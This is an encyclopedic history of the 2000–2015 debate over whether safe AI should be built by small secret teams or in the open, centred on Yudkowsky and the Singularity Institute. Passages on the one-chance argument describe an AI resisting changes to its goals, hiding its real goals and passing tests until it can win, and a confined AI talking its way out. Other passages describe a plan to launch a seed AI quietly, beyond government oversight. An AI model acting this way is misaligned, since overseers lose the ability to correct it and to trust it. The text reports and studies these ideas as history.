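# Small secret teams or open collaboration: the early debate over how to build safe AI, 2000 to 2015

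## What was the dispute about, and who took part?

From about 2000 to 2015, a small circle of researchers, writers and donors argued over who should build the first machine more intelligent than humans. Some thought a small team should build it in secret. Others thought the work would be faster or safer if many people could see it and take part. They argued mostly on mailing lists and blogs. The period ends with the launch of the laboratory OpenAI in December 2015.

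### The machine they had in mind

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine able to do the full range of human intellectual work. A superintelligence is a machine far more capable than humans at nearly all of that work. The people in the debate had built neither, and they disagreed about how quickly an AGI would become a superintelligence.

Most of them started from an argument by the statistician I. J. Good, who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than any human at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and the machines it designed would be better still at designing the next ones. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), by Luke Muehlhauser, a later participant, traces the idea to a 1959 text by Good.

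The argument implies that the machine would keep improving, but not how fast. If the first round of redesign takes a year and each later round takes half as long as the one before it, any number of rounds fits inside two years. If instead the problems get harder as fast as the machine gets better at solving them, each round still takes a year, and people have time to watch. Participants used the term "hard takeoff" for improvement too fast for people to respond.

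Eliezer Yudkowsky, the self-taught writer at the centre of the debate, expected a hard takeoff, a very rapid rise in machine intelligence. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, seemed not to. In October 2000, in *Re: 'friendly AI' research*, Yudkowsky described Goertzel as picturing a machine whose intelligence would grow slowly inside an ordinary human economy. Yudkowsky hoped to change Goertzel's mind or, failing that, to persuade him that it made sense to design for the fast case anyway. A builder could accept the second point and still think a hard takeoff unlikely.

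Yudkowsky's route to superintelligence was a "seed AI", a program that would repeatedly improve its own design. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) described it as "initially dumber than human, but capable of redesigning itself". The "Singularity" was the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge had argued that nobody could extrapolate beyond that point. If a seed AI is possible, people have to write only the initial program, and a small group might manage that.

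They would also have to give it the right goals. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) used "Friendly", with a capital letter, for an AI that is benevolent by design. A Friendly AI is a superintelligence that remains good for humanity even after rewriting itself many times.

People cared who built the first self-improving machine because, in a hard takeoff, it would leave every rival behind. Whatever goals it had would then shape everyone's future, whether or not its builders had chosen them well. Versions of this worry are old. In a 1966 book quoted by Muehlhauser, Cade expected that any major nation led by a superior machine intelligence would rise to world domination, and that somebody would build the machine for that very reason. People who thought growth would be slow had less reason to fear the first team, since other machines, firms and governments would still be around to hold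 it in check.

### The institute, the forums and the people

Brian Atkins, Sabine Stoeckel and Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines' wiki page *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. They had discussed the idea that May at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology nonprofit. Some onlookers thought the new institute was a study group. Natasha Vita-More, a member of the Extropians mailing list, asked whether it meant to research the coming Singularity or "exercise a belief system". Yudkowsky answered that it would do neither: "We're here to build the superintelligence." Atkins (2000) quoted his reply with approval in *Re: Simplify! A modest proposal*.

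The Singularity Institute publicly said much the same when it became a tax-exempt charity in 2001. It described its long-term purpose as designing, developing and teaching the seed AI that would become the first AI beyond human level, in a notice the Foresight Institute posted as *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*.

Its tax filings show that this ambition softened over time. Timelines gives the stated mission from 2000 to 2006 as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". In 2007 the institute added the aim of fostering a research community. By 2013 it wanted to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence had a positive impact, and to build such an intelligence itself only "as necessary". On 30 January 2013 it announced a new name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. Singularity University had bought the institute's annual conference, the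 Singularity Summit, eight weeks earlier.

The oldest of the forums was the Extropians list, which opened in 1991 for people who hoped that technology would free humans from ageing and other limits. Finney, Hanson and colleagues debated Vinge's idea of the singularity with him there in September 1998 (*15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, 1998). Yudkowsky started a second list, SL4, in February 2000. Its name stands for "Shock Level Four", the top of his scale for how startling an idea about the future is. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST* (2002), he told newcomers that members usually preferred advanced topics to going over the basics. Arguments also spread between lists. When Hibbard attacked Yudkowsky's reasoning about machine learning in *Re: Two draft papers* (2006), he sent the message to SL4 and three other lists.

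The debate then moved to blogs. The economist Robin Hanson opened Overcoming Bias in November 2006, and Yudkowsky wrote there almost daily. In February 2009 Yudkowsky used those posts to start LessWrong, a group blog. Activity on LessWrong peaked between 2011 and 2013, by the site's own account.

Ten people recur throughout:

- Eliezer Yudkowsky was twenty when he published his first plan for building a superintelligence, and he did most of the institute's early research.
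- Ben Goertzel designed an AI system called Webmind, served as the institute's director of research from 2007 to 2010, and led the open-source project OpenCog.
- Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin, published critiques of the institute's ideas from 2003 and called for public control of AI.
- Robin Hanson, of George Mason University, had worked on AI at Lockheed and NASA before he turned to economics, and doubted that a hard takeoff would happen.
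- Shane Legg, a computer scientist from New Zealand, co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010.
- Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, ran a philosophical mailing list whose overlap with the institute's circle he described in *everything-list and the Singularity*.
- Carl Shulman, later a researcher at the institute, played the human guard in a 2005 role-play in which Yudkowsky, as a confined AI, talked his way out.
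- Luke Muehlhauser arrived at the institute as an intern in April 2011 and was its executive director by November.
- Holden Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and explained in 2012 why it would not recommend this one.
- Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 and wrote the book *Superintelligence* (2014).

Several of them had ties to the institute, so they can't be sorted into two camps. Goertzel worked for it, Bostrom advised it, Dai visited at its invitation, and Hibbard became a research associate there in December 2012, nine years after his first critique. The arguments were mostly among acquaintances who already agreed that the subject was important. People who thought the whole idea absurd seldom joined in.

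### Four things called openness

The word "open" caused much confusion because it has at least four meanings. A project can be open in any one of these senses without being open in the others.

Open code is code that anyone may read, copy and change. Yudkowsky called for an AI architecture of this kind in his plan of January 2000, and Goertzel's OpenCog followed in 2008.

Research without code to run can also be open if researchers publish their designs and results. In April 2001 Adrian Tymes urged Yudkowsky to post notes detailed enough for a stranger to build his system from them. *Making HAL Your Pal* (Arctic Fox, 2001) reproduced the appeal for the Extropians. Tymes made it because he thought a lone designer of something so complex would never finish and could easily deceive himself about how well he had organised his ideas. He admitted that he had deceived himself in this way.

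The early participants said little about model weights, the numbers that a program learns in training, because many of them expected people to write the crucial parts of an AI by hand. A developer can release weights while keeping the training data and methods private, as Meta did with its Llama 2 language model in 2023.

Finally, openness can mean giving people outside a project a say in what it builds and when it runs the result. Hibbard cared most about this kind of openness. In a 2005 comment that he keeps on his web page, *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, he wrote that humanity must "exercise collective, democratic control over this technology". Publishing code or research doesn't secure that control, since a company can give away its software while one founder makes every decision. A laboratory can also submit its decisions to outside auditors without publishing any code.

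### Five disagreements

The argument about secrecy rested on a more basic one about whether people can notice and correct a mistake once the system is running. In 2001 Yudkowsky was already warning that humanity might get no second chance. A critic on the Extropians list went further, writing that any seed AI that "manages to go critical" would by default become a "Blight", the name of a murderous superintelligence in one of Vinge's novels. *Re: fluffy funny or hungry beaver?* (2002) replied that someone clever enough to build a seed AI would not by default botch it. Both men argued about the builders' competence before the launch because neither had much hope of fixing the system afterwards.

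Hanson and Yudkowsky debated a separate question, whether a small team could win at all, on Overcoming Bias in late 2008. MIRI later published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). If progress needs thousands of improvements spread over a whole economy, a closed team is neither a threat nor a help. If a few insights are enough, a closed team might build advanced AI first, whether it is careful or careless.

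That possibility made publication contentious. A published result helps careful and careless builders alike, and it may feed race dynamics, the pressure on competing developers to cut safety work to finish first. An author who withholds a result loses the corrections and help that readers might have offered. Yudkowsky and three colleagues worked on the mathematics of Friendly AI between 2005 and 2007 and published almost none of it, partly because they did not want to speed up AGI before the safety work was ready.

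In 2011 Karnofsky asked Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who gave money to the institute, whether it had produced papers or tools likely to help make AI friendly. In the conversation, which GiveWell (2011) published, Tallinn said that he had limited knowledge of the institute's research and that its most important contribution by far was pointing out the problem. This is weak evidence about the quality of the research, but it shows that a well-informed donor was not backing the institute because of research he had examined.

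The last disagreement was about the builders' character. If a handful of people are to choose the goals of the most powerful machine in the world, others need some reason to trust them, and Yudkowsky's manner did not always give them one. In his reply to Vita-More, he said that the institute's course of action was "known to be significantly more promising than any other". Hibbard answered that no small group should hold such power, whatever its intentions.

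The answers to these questions depend on one another. Someone who believes that mistakes are final and that a small team can win has to care about both review and character, which matter less if mistakes can be corrected. Yudkowsky held both beliefs for most of the period, and much of what alarmed his critics about a closed team follows from his own premises.

### Dates

The dates below come from Timelines, except those for DeepMind and OpenAI.

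| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2000 | Yudkowsky publishes *The Plan to Singularity* |
| 27 July 2000 | Atkins, Stoeckel and Yudkowsky found the Singularity Institute |
| 15 June 2001 | The institute releases *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* |
| 2008 | Goertzel starts OpenCog with a grant from the institute |
| November to December 2008 | Hanson and Yudkowsky debate the intelligence explosion |
| February 2009 | Yudkowsky starts LessWrong |
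| 2010 | Demis Hassabis, Legg and Mustafa Suleyman found DeepMind |
| 11 May 2012 | Karnofsky publishes his critique of the institute |
| 30 January 2013 | The institute announces its new name, MIRI |
| July to September 2014 | Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appears |
| 2 to 5 January 2015 | Academics and MIRI staff meet at an AI safety conference in Puerto Rico |
| December 2015 | OpenAI launches |

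### What survives of the argument

The dispute left more written material than most scientific disputes do. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* (2026) makes some 130,000 messages by about 2,000 authors searchable, or 256,000 messages including those from the successor list. Most of the links in the old messages are dead, so readers often can't open the essays that the messages argue about.

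Other gaps are deliberate. Muehlhauser explains that he could republish only later discussions from the Extropians list, because subscribers before 1998 had agreed to keep theirs private. Yudkowsky also ran a restricted list for people who wanted to bring about the Singularity. In *LIST: Singularitarians* (1999), he told members to treat every post as semi-confidential unless its author had marked it public, and threatened to remove anyone who leaked. In *Singularitarians policy* (1999), he considered weekly summaries for outsiders, perhaps with names and proprietary ideas removed. Members learned of his plan for the Singularity in September 1999, more than three months before the public did, and the confidentiality rule covered anything they said about it on the list in the meantime.

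Surviving copies of even the public texts can differ from the originals. The copy of *The Plan to Singularity* on one mirror site differs somewhat from what readers saw in January 2000, because it is a revision from April 2001, to which Yudkowsky had added notes saying that much of the plan was obsolete.

Some histories of the field were written by people who worked in it. Muehlhauser was running the institute when he wrote *AI Risk and Opportunity* (2012), in which he apologised for giving Yudkowsky more space than Hanson or Bostrom. Several readers still complained about the reverent tone. Sandberg (2024) is franker than most about the difficulty of writing as an insider. He describes *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, his report on Bostrom's institute, where he worked, as an oral history that is neither unbiased nor complete.

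## Why did the first plan change from open source to a private team?

The first detailed plan in this dispute called for open source. In *SITE*, Yudkowsky (2000) told the Extropians list on 1 January that he meant to reach the Singularity by starting an open-source AI project and letting an industry grow around it, with 2010 as his target date. Within sixteen months he had given up the open-source part because of cost and the practicalities of programming, and he did not say that open work would be dangerous.

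### Aicore, Flare and an industry

Yudkowsky was in a hurry because of nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules. He thought it was the technology most likely to kill everyone, and he wanted a seed AI finished before anyone could fight a war with nanotechnology. He thought the deadline was probably 2010 and hoped to finish by 2005. He didn't think any single team could work that fast. A mind was so complicated that a lone project would spend its whole budget on a few simple algorithms and on crude versions of the tools it needed to write anything better. He compared the task to the growth of the Web, where small groups had written the core standards and everyone else had supplied the pages.

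The core standard for AI would be a program called Aicore. It would supply general skills such as planning, prediction and the analysis of causes, and other programmers would add modules for particular subjects. Yudkowsky called these domain modules "domdules". He expected each one to represent its subject in data, notice simple facts about the data, understand how those facts bore on a goal, and invent designs that met the goal. A programmer who wanted to analyse a company's cash flow would write the data structures and the routines for noticing facts about the data. If Aicore had learned elsewhere how to look for anomalies, it could, after some practice, look for them in the company's accounts too.

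Flare was to be a new programming language. It would use XML, a text format that labels every item with tags, to represent programs, their data and, in the full version, their running state. Since anyone can add tags to XML, a programmer or an AI could attach notes to any part of a program. Yudkowsky had half a megabyte of notes on Flare but no finished design. He still wanted to start with it because it was easier to build and far easier to explain than Aicore, and a popular language would bring the institute users, contacts and credibility.

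Yudkowsky then expected businesses to adopt the AI and improve it for their own purposes. By his figure, information technology accounted for half of all capital spending in the United States, so firms had good reason to want an AI that found bugs and made programming cheaper. The product also served his larger aim, since an AI that understands source code has part of what it needs to rewrite itself. He expected to build Elisson, the seed AI proper, from the later versions of Aicore.

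He called his development times wild guesses. Flare's first version might be public within a year after he handed it to another programmer. Aicore would do something impressive after two or three years and have a substantial number of users after four at the earliest, which left six years for everything else.

### Why he wanted the code open

Open code was a way to get all this done quickly. Yudkowsky argued that a good enough idea attracts more programmers to an open project, whereas in a closed one each good idea gives the staff more work. Volunteers would test and debug the core, and some would improve its design. He drew on the essays of Eric Raymond, a programmer who had tried to explain the success of Linux, an operating system that volunteers wrote together over the internet. Raymond had observed that every obstacle to contributing drives people away. Yudkowsky therefore wanted a relaxed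 community in which a believer in the Singularity had no advantage over any other coder in a technical argument.

He rejected venture capital on the same grounds. He predicted that an investor would insist on owning the architecture, and that the project would end up with ten paid developers instead of one paid developer and a thousand volunteers. He also saw patents as a threat, because a US patent lasts twenty years and he thought he had ten. He proposed a "patentleft" licence, under which anyone who wrote a module for Aicore and patented it would automatically give open-source projects permission to use the invention.

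Yudkowsky hoped that outsiders would find bugs and contribute designs, but he did not propose to ask them whether the machine had the right goals or whether anyone should switch it on.

### Who would make the final decisions

Yudkowsky most wanted to keep the institute's own directors away from those questions. He described a "nightmare scenario" in which the engineers tell the board that the seed AI is almost ready to run. The directors are donors who liked the idea of the Singularity but never quite believed in it. They lose their nerve, or they meddle with the design and demand something like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which Yudkowsky thought unworkable.

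Eliezer Yudkowsky asked who should decide how to program the AI and answered, "Well, me, of course." He was partly joking, and then gave an answer that anyone else could accept too, which was that whoever knew the most about the seed AI should decide. He hoped to find a replacement for himself. He reasoned that a person who understood the machine that well was unlikely to do anything blatantly suicidal with it. This is a weak safeguard, because someone can understand a machine thoroughly and still choose bad goals for it or make a mistake that isn't blatant.

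He considered wider forms of control and rejected them. He thought a vote among supporters of the Singularity would only give power to whoever chose the voters. A vote of the whole planet probably wouldn't help either, because he saw the deep questions about the Singularity as engineering questions. He conceded that the engineers might get them wrong, but he thought it worse to make the matter political, since then the government and every television commentator could claim a say. Hibbard, who called for democratic control, would later argue that the public was entitled to a say.

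In a section of the Plan called "The open organization", Yudkowsky explained how the engineers could resist their board. The code would be open source, so the institute couldn't withhold it from them. Their contracts would let them leave together without penalty. The institute would publish its accounts and salaries, and departing staff could take its contact lists, though ten or more of them might have to ask jointly for sensitive information. If the directors interfered badly enough, the engineers could answer, "We'll pack up our code and leave." The patent licence was consistent with this design because it gave rights to every open-source project, not only to the institute.

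The threat of a breakaway group would have been a real check on the board, though such a group would have needed at least one large donor and perhaps a supercomputer. The public would have had much less power. They could have read the accounts, read and copied the code, and sent in suggestions, but they could not have stopped a launch. Yudkowsky planned to run the final program quietly, on rented hardware if necessary, and to keep it private until the superintelligence had made enough tiny machines to disable nuclear weapons. If a government banned AI research, the project would move abroad or go underground. He thought that, if possible, perhaps all of this should happen without ever becoming a public policy issue.

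### When the plan changed

Yudkowsky later added a note at the top of the Plan saying that the institute "does not currently plan to develop via an open-source method". Instead, a private research team would design the seed AI in three stages, and the AI industry might turn out to be unnecessary. He attributed the change to a better understanding of seed AI, which might make it possible to build one with fewer resources. He kept the old strategy as a fallback in case the problem proved harder than he expected. The note mentions the institute's founding in July 2000, and he last changed the page on 25 April 2001, so he wrote it between those dates.

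Messages to the Extropians list narrow the interval. On 24 September 2000, Yudkowsky told Samantha Atkins, another member, that he expected the seed AI to cost less in total than a typical large corporation had spent on Y2K, the fault that made old software misread dates after 1999. He no longer thought in terms of the greatest project in human history. Forty-one minutes later, he wrote that "expect" had been too strong a word. The better he understood AI, the fewer resources he thought it would need, but for all he knew his estimate would start rising thirty seconds after the project began. In the Plan, he had been confident of reaching the Singularity only with between $100 million and $1 billion.

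In April 2001 Samantha Atkins wrote about the decision against open source as something the list already knew about. That same month Brian Atkins, the institute's director, warned that any older document Yudkowsky had not updated since the previous autumn was "most definitely out of date". The plan therefore probably changed in the autumn of 2000.

The lower estimate undercut the main argument for openness. Yudkowsky had wanted an industry because he thought no private team could afford the work. If a small team could afford it, he no longer needed the industry or the volunteers. Going private also meant giving up a check on the board that he had valued, because engineers who quit a private project can't count on taking the code with them. His note offered no replacement.

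### Tymes's objection

Some of the would-be volunteers were unhappy. On 19 April 2001 *Wired* published *Making HAL Your Pal* (McCullagh, 2001), a profile of Yudkowsky that called his life's work "an undeniably unusual pursuit". A member forwarded it to the Extropians, and by the end of the day they were quarrelling about why there was still nothing to build.

Tymes had a personal grievance. Many months earlier he had offered to help write Flare, and Yudkowsky had asked him to wait for notes that never came. Tymes couldn't tell whether Yudkowsky had mismanaged the notes or they did not exist. To support his warning that a designer with unpublished notes can deceive himself, he gave an example from his own work. He had posted a calculator for plasma engines to the list and only afterwards noticed an error in one of its equations. Nobody else had reported the error, so the example is better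 evidence that writing things out helps than that readers do.

Yudkowsky replied within half an hour, citing a lack of time but not addressing the charge of self-deception. He said the institute had one full-time worker, who was busy with his paper on Friendly AI. He added that he could write quickly for a definite purpose. When Goertzel asked how to make Webmind friendly, he had dropped everything and written a paper with diagrams in about a week, but Webmind folded soon afterward.

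"You missed my point," Tymes answered. He said he had been volunteering to run Flare himself, and that Yudkowsky would remain the only full-time worker until he let other people help. Samantha Atkins agreed with Tymes, writing that some people who would gladly donate their time would not write significant code without an assurance that it would be open source.

That evening Tymes raised a more specific doubt. The Plan seemed to need Flare for its later stages, but without a specification nobody could see how Flare would solve the problems Yudkowsky had assigned to it. Brian Atkins replied that Flare was nice to have but not necessary. The institute would start coding late that year in Python, an existing language, and could probably struggle along without Flare for good. But Tymes had read the Plan correctly. Yudkowsky had argued in it that a seed AI would need a compiler able to improve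 itself, and that such a compiler would need Flare. Atkins's reply strongly supports Tymes's point, because an outsider had no way to tell whether that requirement had been dropped or had never been as firm as it seemed.

Five days later Yudkowsky gave another critic, Matthew Gingell, a fuller defence. He said that he was documenting a large design one piece at a time, that there would always be pieces he hadn't reached, and that people should discuss the ones he had finished. This was fair as far as Friendly AI went. Yudkowsky (2001) had released 740 kilobytes of text for open comment in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* the day before the quarrel began, and Brian Atkins half-seriously suggested a free lunch for anyone whose comment led to a change. The institute kept publishing theory after it had decided to close the code.

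### Three reasons from engineering

On 12 July 2001 a list member who signed as Reason asked why the institute had no project on SourceForge, a website where volunteers wrote software together, and whether such help would damage the mission in any way. Yudkowsky replied that he had read Raymond, whom he had cited in the Plan in favour of open source, and had learned that the method suits some projects better than others. He did not argue from safety, although the question clearly invited it.

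He argued that open source works best when people already understand what they are building. Linux followed earlier versions of the Unix operating system, but no one had yet built a general intelligence. Reason did not think this was an objection to open source in particular, since any software project is doomed if nobody knows where it is going. He thought a mostly complete high-level design would be enough to start dividing up the work.

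An open project also has trouble getting started without running code that does something impressive, and an AI might need a great deal of programming before it did anything at all. Reason replied that a half-finished tool or a bare framework attracts programmers well enough. Yudkowsky had also seen this difficulty in the Plan, and had intended to pay developers to write the first working version before the volunteers arrived.

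Finally, he thought a very tightly knit team would have to build an AI, at least in the early stages, because volunteers scattered across the internet could coordinate only loosely. Reason agreed about the initial design. But in every project Reason had encountered, at least 80 per cent of the programming time was spent implementing parts that somebody had already specified, and Reason asked why an AI would be different.

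Yudkowsky replied that a mind is more complicated than that. Everyone on the team would need deep understanding and continuous creativity, he said, and the problem would expand as they tried to solve it. If he could separate some part behind a clear interface, he might give it to a part-time volunteer, who would still be working on a closed-source project. The two of them disagreed about whether a mind divides neatly into modules. If it does, strangers can write most of it, and Yudkowsky had based the Plan, with its domdules, on the assumption that much of it does. They couldn't settle the question because neither had built a mind.

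Yudkowsky kept open source for tools. The institute released some material on the Flare language that July, and the announcement, *PROJ*, invited programmers to decide whether such an open-source language interested them. In *Fwd*, Myshkin accepted the post of project leader on the institute board's recommendation.

The private team took longer to form. In February 2002 Yudkowsky wrote that the institute's priority was "more internal design documents, not more publications", so that a project could begin as soon as someone funded it. Harvey Newstrom, a reader of the list, offered to sign a non-disclosure agreement and pay to see the documents. Yudkowsky had about 250 kilobytes of notes but nothing readable enough to sell, and he had not yet assembled the programmers who were going to use the notes.

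### When danger became a reason for closure

Yudkowsky already saw danger in these years. "One gets it right the first time," he wrote of designing an AI in September 2000. But he did not yet connect the danger with publication. In the Plan he had said that he wasn't worried about other people making crude AIs from what he posted, because anyone bright enough to do it without his help was bright enough to think through the strategy as well. He was more guarded about Flare, since a poor imitation might spoil its debut. In 2004 he admitted that he had once been mistaken about "the inevitable benevolence of SIs" (superintelligences), a belief that would have given him little reason to guard a design.

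He feared that publicity would bring opposition. In his September exchange with Samantha Atkins he suggested, with some irony, that talking to more people would only raise the odds that somebody would lynch him or shut him down. That is a reason for discretion, but it concerns the project's safety.

When the Extropians discussed danger, they often used it to argue for speed or openness. On 30 April 2001 Yudkowsky attacked the computer scientist Bill Joy's proposal that researchers give up the most dangerous technologies. If giving them up had a 1 per cent chance of removing all risk to humanity's survival and a 99 per cent chance of leaving a 60 per cent risk, the overall risk would be 0.99 × 60, or 59.4 per cent, far worse than accepting a 20 per cent risk from the start. He wanted to avoid "AI or nanotechnology being created in secrecy by rogue factions". In February 2002 Robert Bradbury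 urged everyone to choose open-source software, because an amoral AI might escape through closed programs. Yudkowsky doubted that open-source software would make much difference to an AI.

People on the SL4 list were discussing runaway AI by October 2000, when someone writing for the institute forwarded a question about it from the list to Goertzel. They were discussing an open-source seed AI by April 2001, when Arctic Fox directed Tymes to recent discussions there. Engineering arguments for small teams were still circulating years later. Corwin (2005), in *Fwd*, forwarded to SL4 an exchange in which Michael Wilson doubted "the real value of a large implementation team".

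By then Yudkowsky's own view had hardened. He wrote in January 2005 that everyone would die if Goertzel's next system, Novamente, ever reached its goal. He and his colleagues published little of their mathematics from 2005 to 2007, partly because they feared speeding up AGI. He had not given this reason in July 2001 or February 2002, so he probably adopted it between February 2002 and 2005.

Opinions about Eurisko, an old program by Douglas Lenat, changed in the same way. Lenat had used it to find new game strategies and circuit designs, and in the Plan Yudkowsky called it the best existing example of a seed AI. He wrote that a thousand programmers would be playing with it if its source code were available. By the summer of 2009, some LessWrong readers wanted to rewrite the program from Lenat's papers. In the discussion, *Let's reimplement Eurisko*, one commenter was glad that the code remained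 unpublished, because that approach led "only to AGI" and not to Friendly AI.

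## Could a mistake in the first superintelligence be corrected?

Yudkowsky came to see secrecy as a safety measure because he thought people would get only one attempt at a superintelligence, since one that went wrong would already be too powerful for anyone to repair or switch off. Yudkowsky (2006) described this danger at length in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a draft chapter for a book that Bostrom was editing with Milan Cirkovic. During his debate with Hanson, he listed his positions almost without justification in *What I Think, If Not Why* (Yudkowsky, 2008).

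### The one-chance argument

The argument starts from the rapid self-improvement that Yudkowsky expected. A processor running at two billion cycles a second performs about 10^15 sequential steps in a week and about 10^17 in two years. He thought his argument would hold even if the self-improvement took two years.

Hanson pointed out that if the world noticed such an AI after one year, the world might have another year to destroy it. Someone, apparently Yudkowsky, answered that the growth would happen inside a single project, and that people had previously kept secrets for two years. But hiding the AI from meddlers would also hide it from anyone who might stop it in time. Another reader asked what the team would do if a member threatened to go public unless his colleagues changed the AI's goals.

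Next, Yudkowsky argued that the AI's goals would become fixed. While it was still clumsy, it might change them by accident as it rewrote its own code. Eventually it would be able to rewrite itself without such accidents, and then "its values freeze (forever)". It would also have a reason to stop people from changing them. A program trying to calculate the digits of pi would calculate fewer of them if someone gave it a different goal, so it would try to prevent the change. It could do this without fearing death or loving power, as long as it was capable enough to get its way.

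A wrong goal at that stage would probably be fatal, because people would be in the way of most goals that leave them out. Yudkowsky's usual example was a paperclip-making machine that, without hating anyone, could turn people's atoms into paperclips. He included it in a list of premises he put to the economist Bryan Caplan. Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not automatically nice, but found the related claims so full of jargon that he couldn't tell whether he agreed with them.

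Yudkowsky thought that testing, the way engineers normally find their mistakes, could not guarantee that an AI had the right values. In 2006 he was most worried that researchers would assemble an AI from working parts without understanding the whole, and wrongly believe that it would be friendly. He told a story, probably a legend, about an army program that learned to pick out photographs with tanks in them. It did well on new photographs but failed in use, because the tank photographs had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days. An AI might likewise pass every test while it is weaker than its makers, for some reason that no longer applies when it is stronger. It might also deceive them. The premises he put to Caplan included an AI that hides its real goals until it is sure of winning.

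The chance of building a safe system depends heavily on whether a team can try again after a failure. Suppose, for illustration, that one design in ten is safe. A team that can survive its failures and try twenty designs has about an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one that works (1 − 0.9^20). If the first failure kills everyone, the chance is 10 per cent. Yudkowsky didn't think the problem was insoluble, and wrote in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (Yudkowsky, 2012) that he would be "pretty relaxed about the outcome" if humanity had two hundred years to work on it and "no penalty for guessing wrong".

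### From one chance to a closed team

In ordinary software, more builders produce more good designs, and the bad ones do little harm. But if one bad design can end the human race, adding builders also makes that more likely. Suppose ten teams each launch a superintelligence that is 90 per cent likely to be safe. The chance that all ten are safe is about 35 per cent, unless an early safe one stops the rest. Muehlhauser made the related point in *AI Risk and Opportunity* that nobody can try several intelligence explosions and see "which one works best", so people have to choose beforehand, by reasoning.

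Someone who accepts all this may well want a few very careful people to build the machine and keep the design secret. Yudkowsky distinguished such people by how well they understood that "a single misstep could be fatal". He wrote that good intentions were common and easy to have. In an October 2013 conversation about MIRI's strategy, published by Open Philanthropy (2013), he said that civilisation was not handling the problem and that MIRI's mission was therefore to handle it.

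The one-chance argument, that a mistake in the first superintelligence would be final, supports leaving the work to a small, secret team only if four other premises also hold. The team must be able to finish before careless ones do, catch its own errors without outside readers, and choose goals that other people could live with. It must also be true that someone will launch a superintelligence anyway, because otherwise it would be safer never to build one.

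Publication is also hard to reverse. A team can publish a secret design later, but it can't take back one it has already published. This is a good reason to wait when nobody knows whether a result is dangerous, and an even better reason to delay launching an AI, since a bad launch does far more harm than a bad paper and is no easier to undo. But withholding a method for making AI safe is also risky, because a rival may launch without it. One of Yudkowsky's readers compared a secret theory of Friendliness to the doomsday device in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which deterred nobody because nobody knew about it.

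### Goertzel's case for learning from early systems

Goertzel was still an adviser to the institute when he published his objections in October 2010. He had written about OpenCog on his blog, and readers influenced by the institute had told him they hoped it would fail. One wrote that anyone who went ahead with an AGI without being completely certain it was safe was "committing the Holocaust".

Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, gave a name to the belief behind these comments. According to the Scary Idea, anyone who builds an advanced AGI without a provably safe design, or something close to one, will very probably cause the end of the human race. Goertzel agreed that AGI could do this. He had never seen a clear argument that it probably would, so he put one together from things he had often heard people at the institute say:

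- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly to humans.
- Human values are complex and fragile, so a machine with roughly human values would soon drift into values that have no place for people.
- Once AGI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
- A hard takeoff will very probably end badly unless it begins with a provably Friendly design.

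He found the claim about random minds reasonably plausible. He thought human values were robust because they had changed over time and already took many forms. This is a weak answer, because those changes happened in human beings, who have similar brains and need one another, whereas a programmer first has to get human values into a machine.

His doubts about the takeoff were more important. He thought one was possible, but very unlikely until some AGI had obviously shown the general intelligence of a very clever person, and he expected progress to that level to be fairly gradual. Gradual progress would give people time to learn. He wanted to build artificial toddlers, video-game characters and robot maids, and study their ethics as well as their thinking. Researchers would work out a theory from the results. Humanity could then decide whether to build a superhuman AI, to pause, or to build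 an "AGI Nanny" that would watch over the human race and keep dangerous technologies in check.

He doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe in advance. A proof about a mathematical machine applies to a real one only if its assumptions about physics are right, and nobody knew how to turn the everyday idea of safety into an exact goal. He had sketched a design called GOLEM that might keep its original goals while it rewrote itself, but it needed far too much computing power. He suspected that any AGI that could run on realistic computing power would be somewhat unpredictable.

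Goertzel also thought delay would lead to more deaths, since AGI could help cure diseases. He accepted that malicious people might take an early system and misuse it, or rush to turn it into a superhuman one. His plan to do the work openly added to that risk.

The plan depends on early systems being too weak to escape, and on lessons from them still applying to much stronger systems. Goertzel gave reasons for the first assumption, but he mostly took the second for granted, and Yudkowsky denied it.

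In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), Muehlhauser asked Goertzel about the essay. Goertzel said he had had much the same argument with half a dozen people from the institute. When Anna Salamon gave a guest lecture to his class in 2010, she said that a superhuman AGI without a theory of Friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. When he asked why, she talked about random minds, and he replied that nobody was proposing to build one. He meant to give his AGI a roughly human design and friendly-looking goals, and then raise it carefully. As he remembered it, she fell back on saying that there was at least some risk and that it was better to be safe than sorry.

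Goertzel wanted the institute to give up the Scary Idea, argue for it rigorously, or admit that it was an intuition. Muehlhauser, the institute's director, largely conceded. He said the view was common at the institute, but that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it, "at least, not to my satisfaction". By then the institute was nearly twelve years old, and its researchers had been asking other people to stop or redirect their work because of this view.

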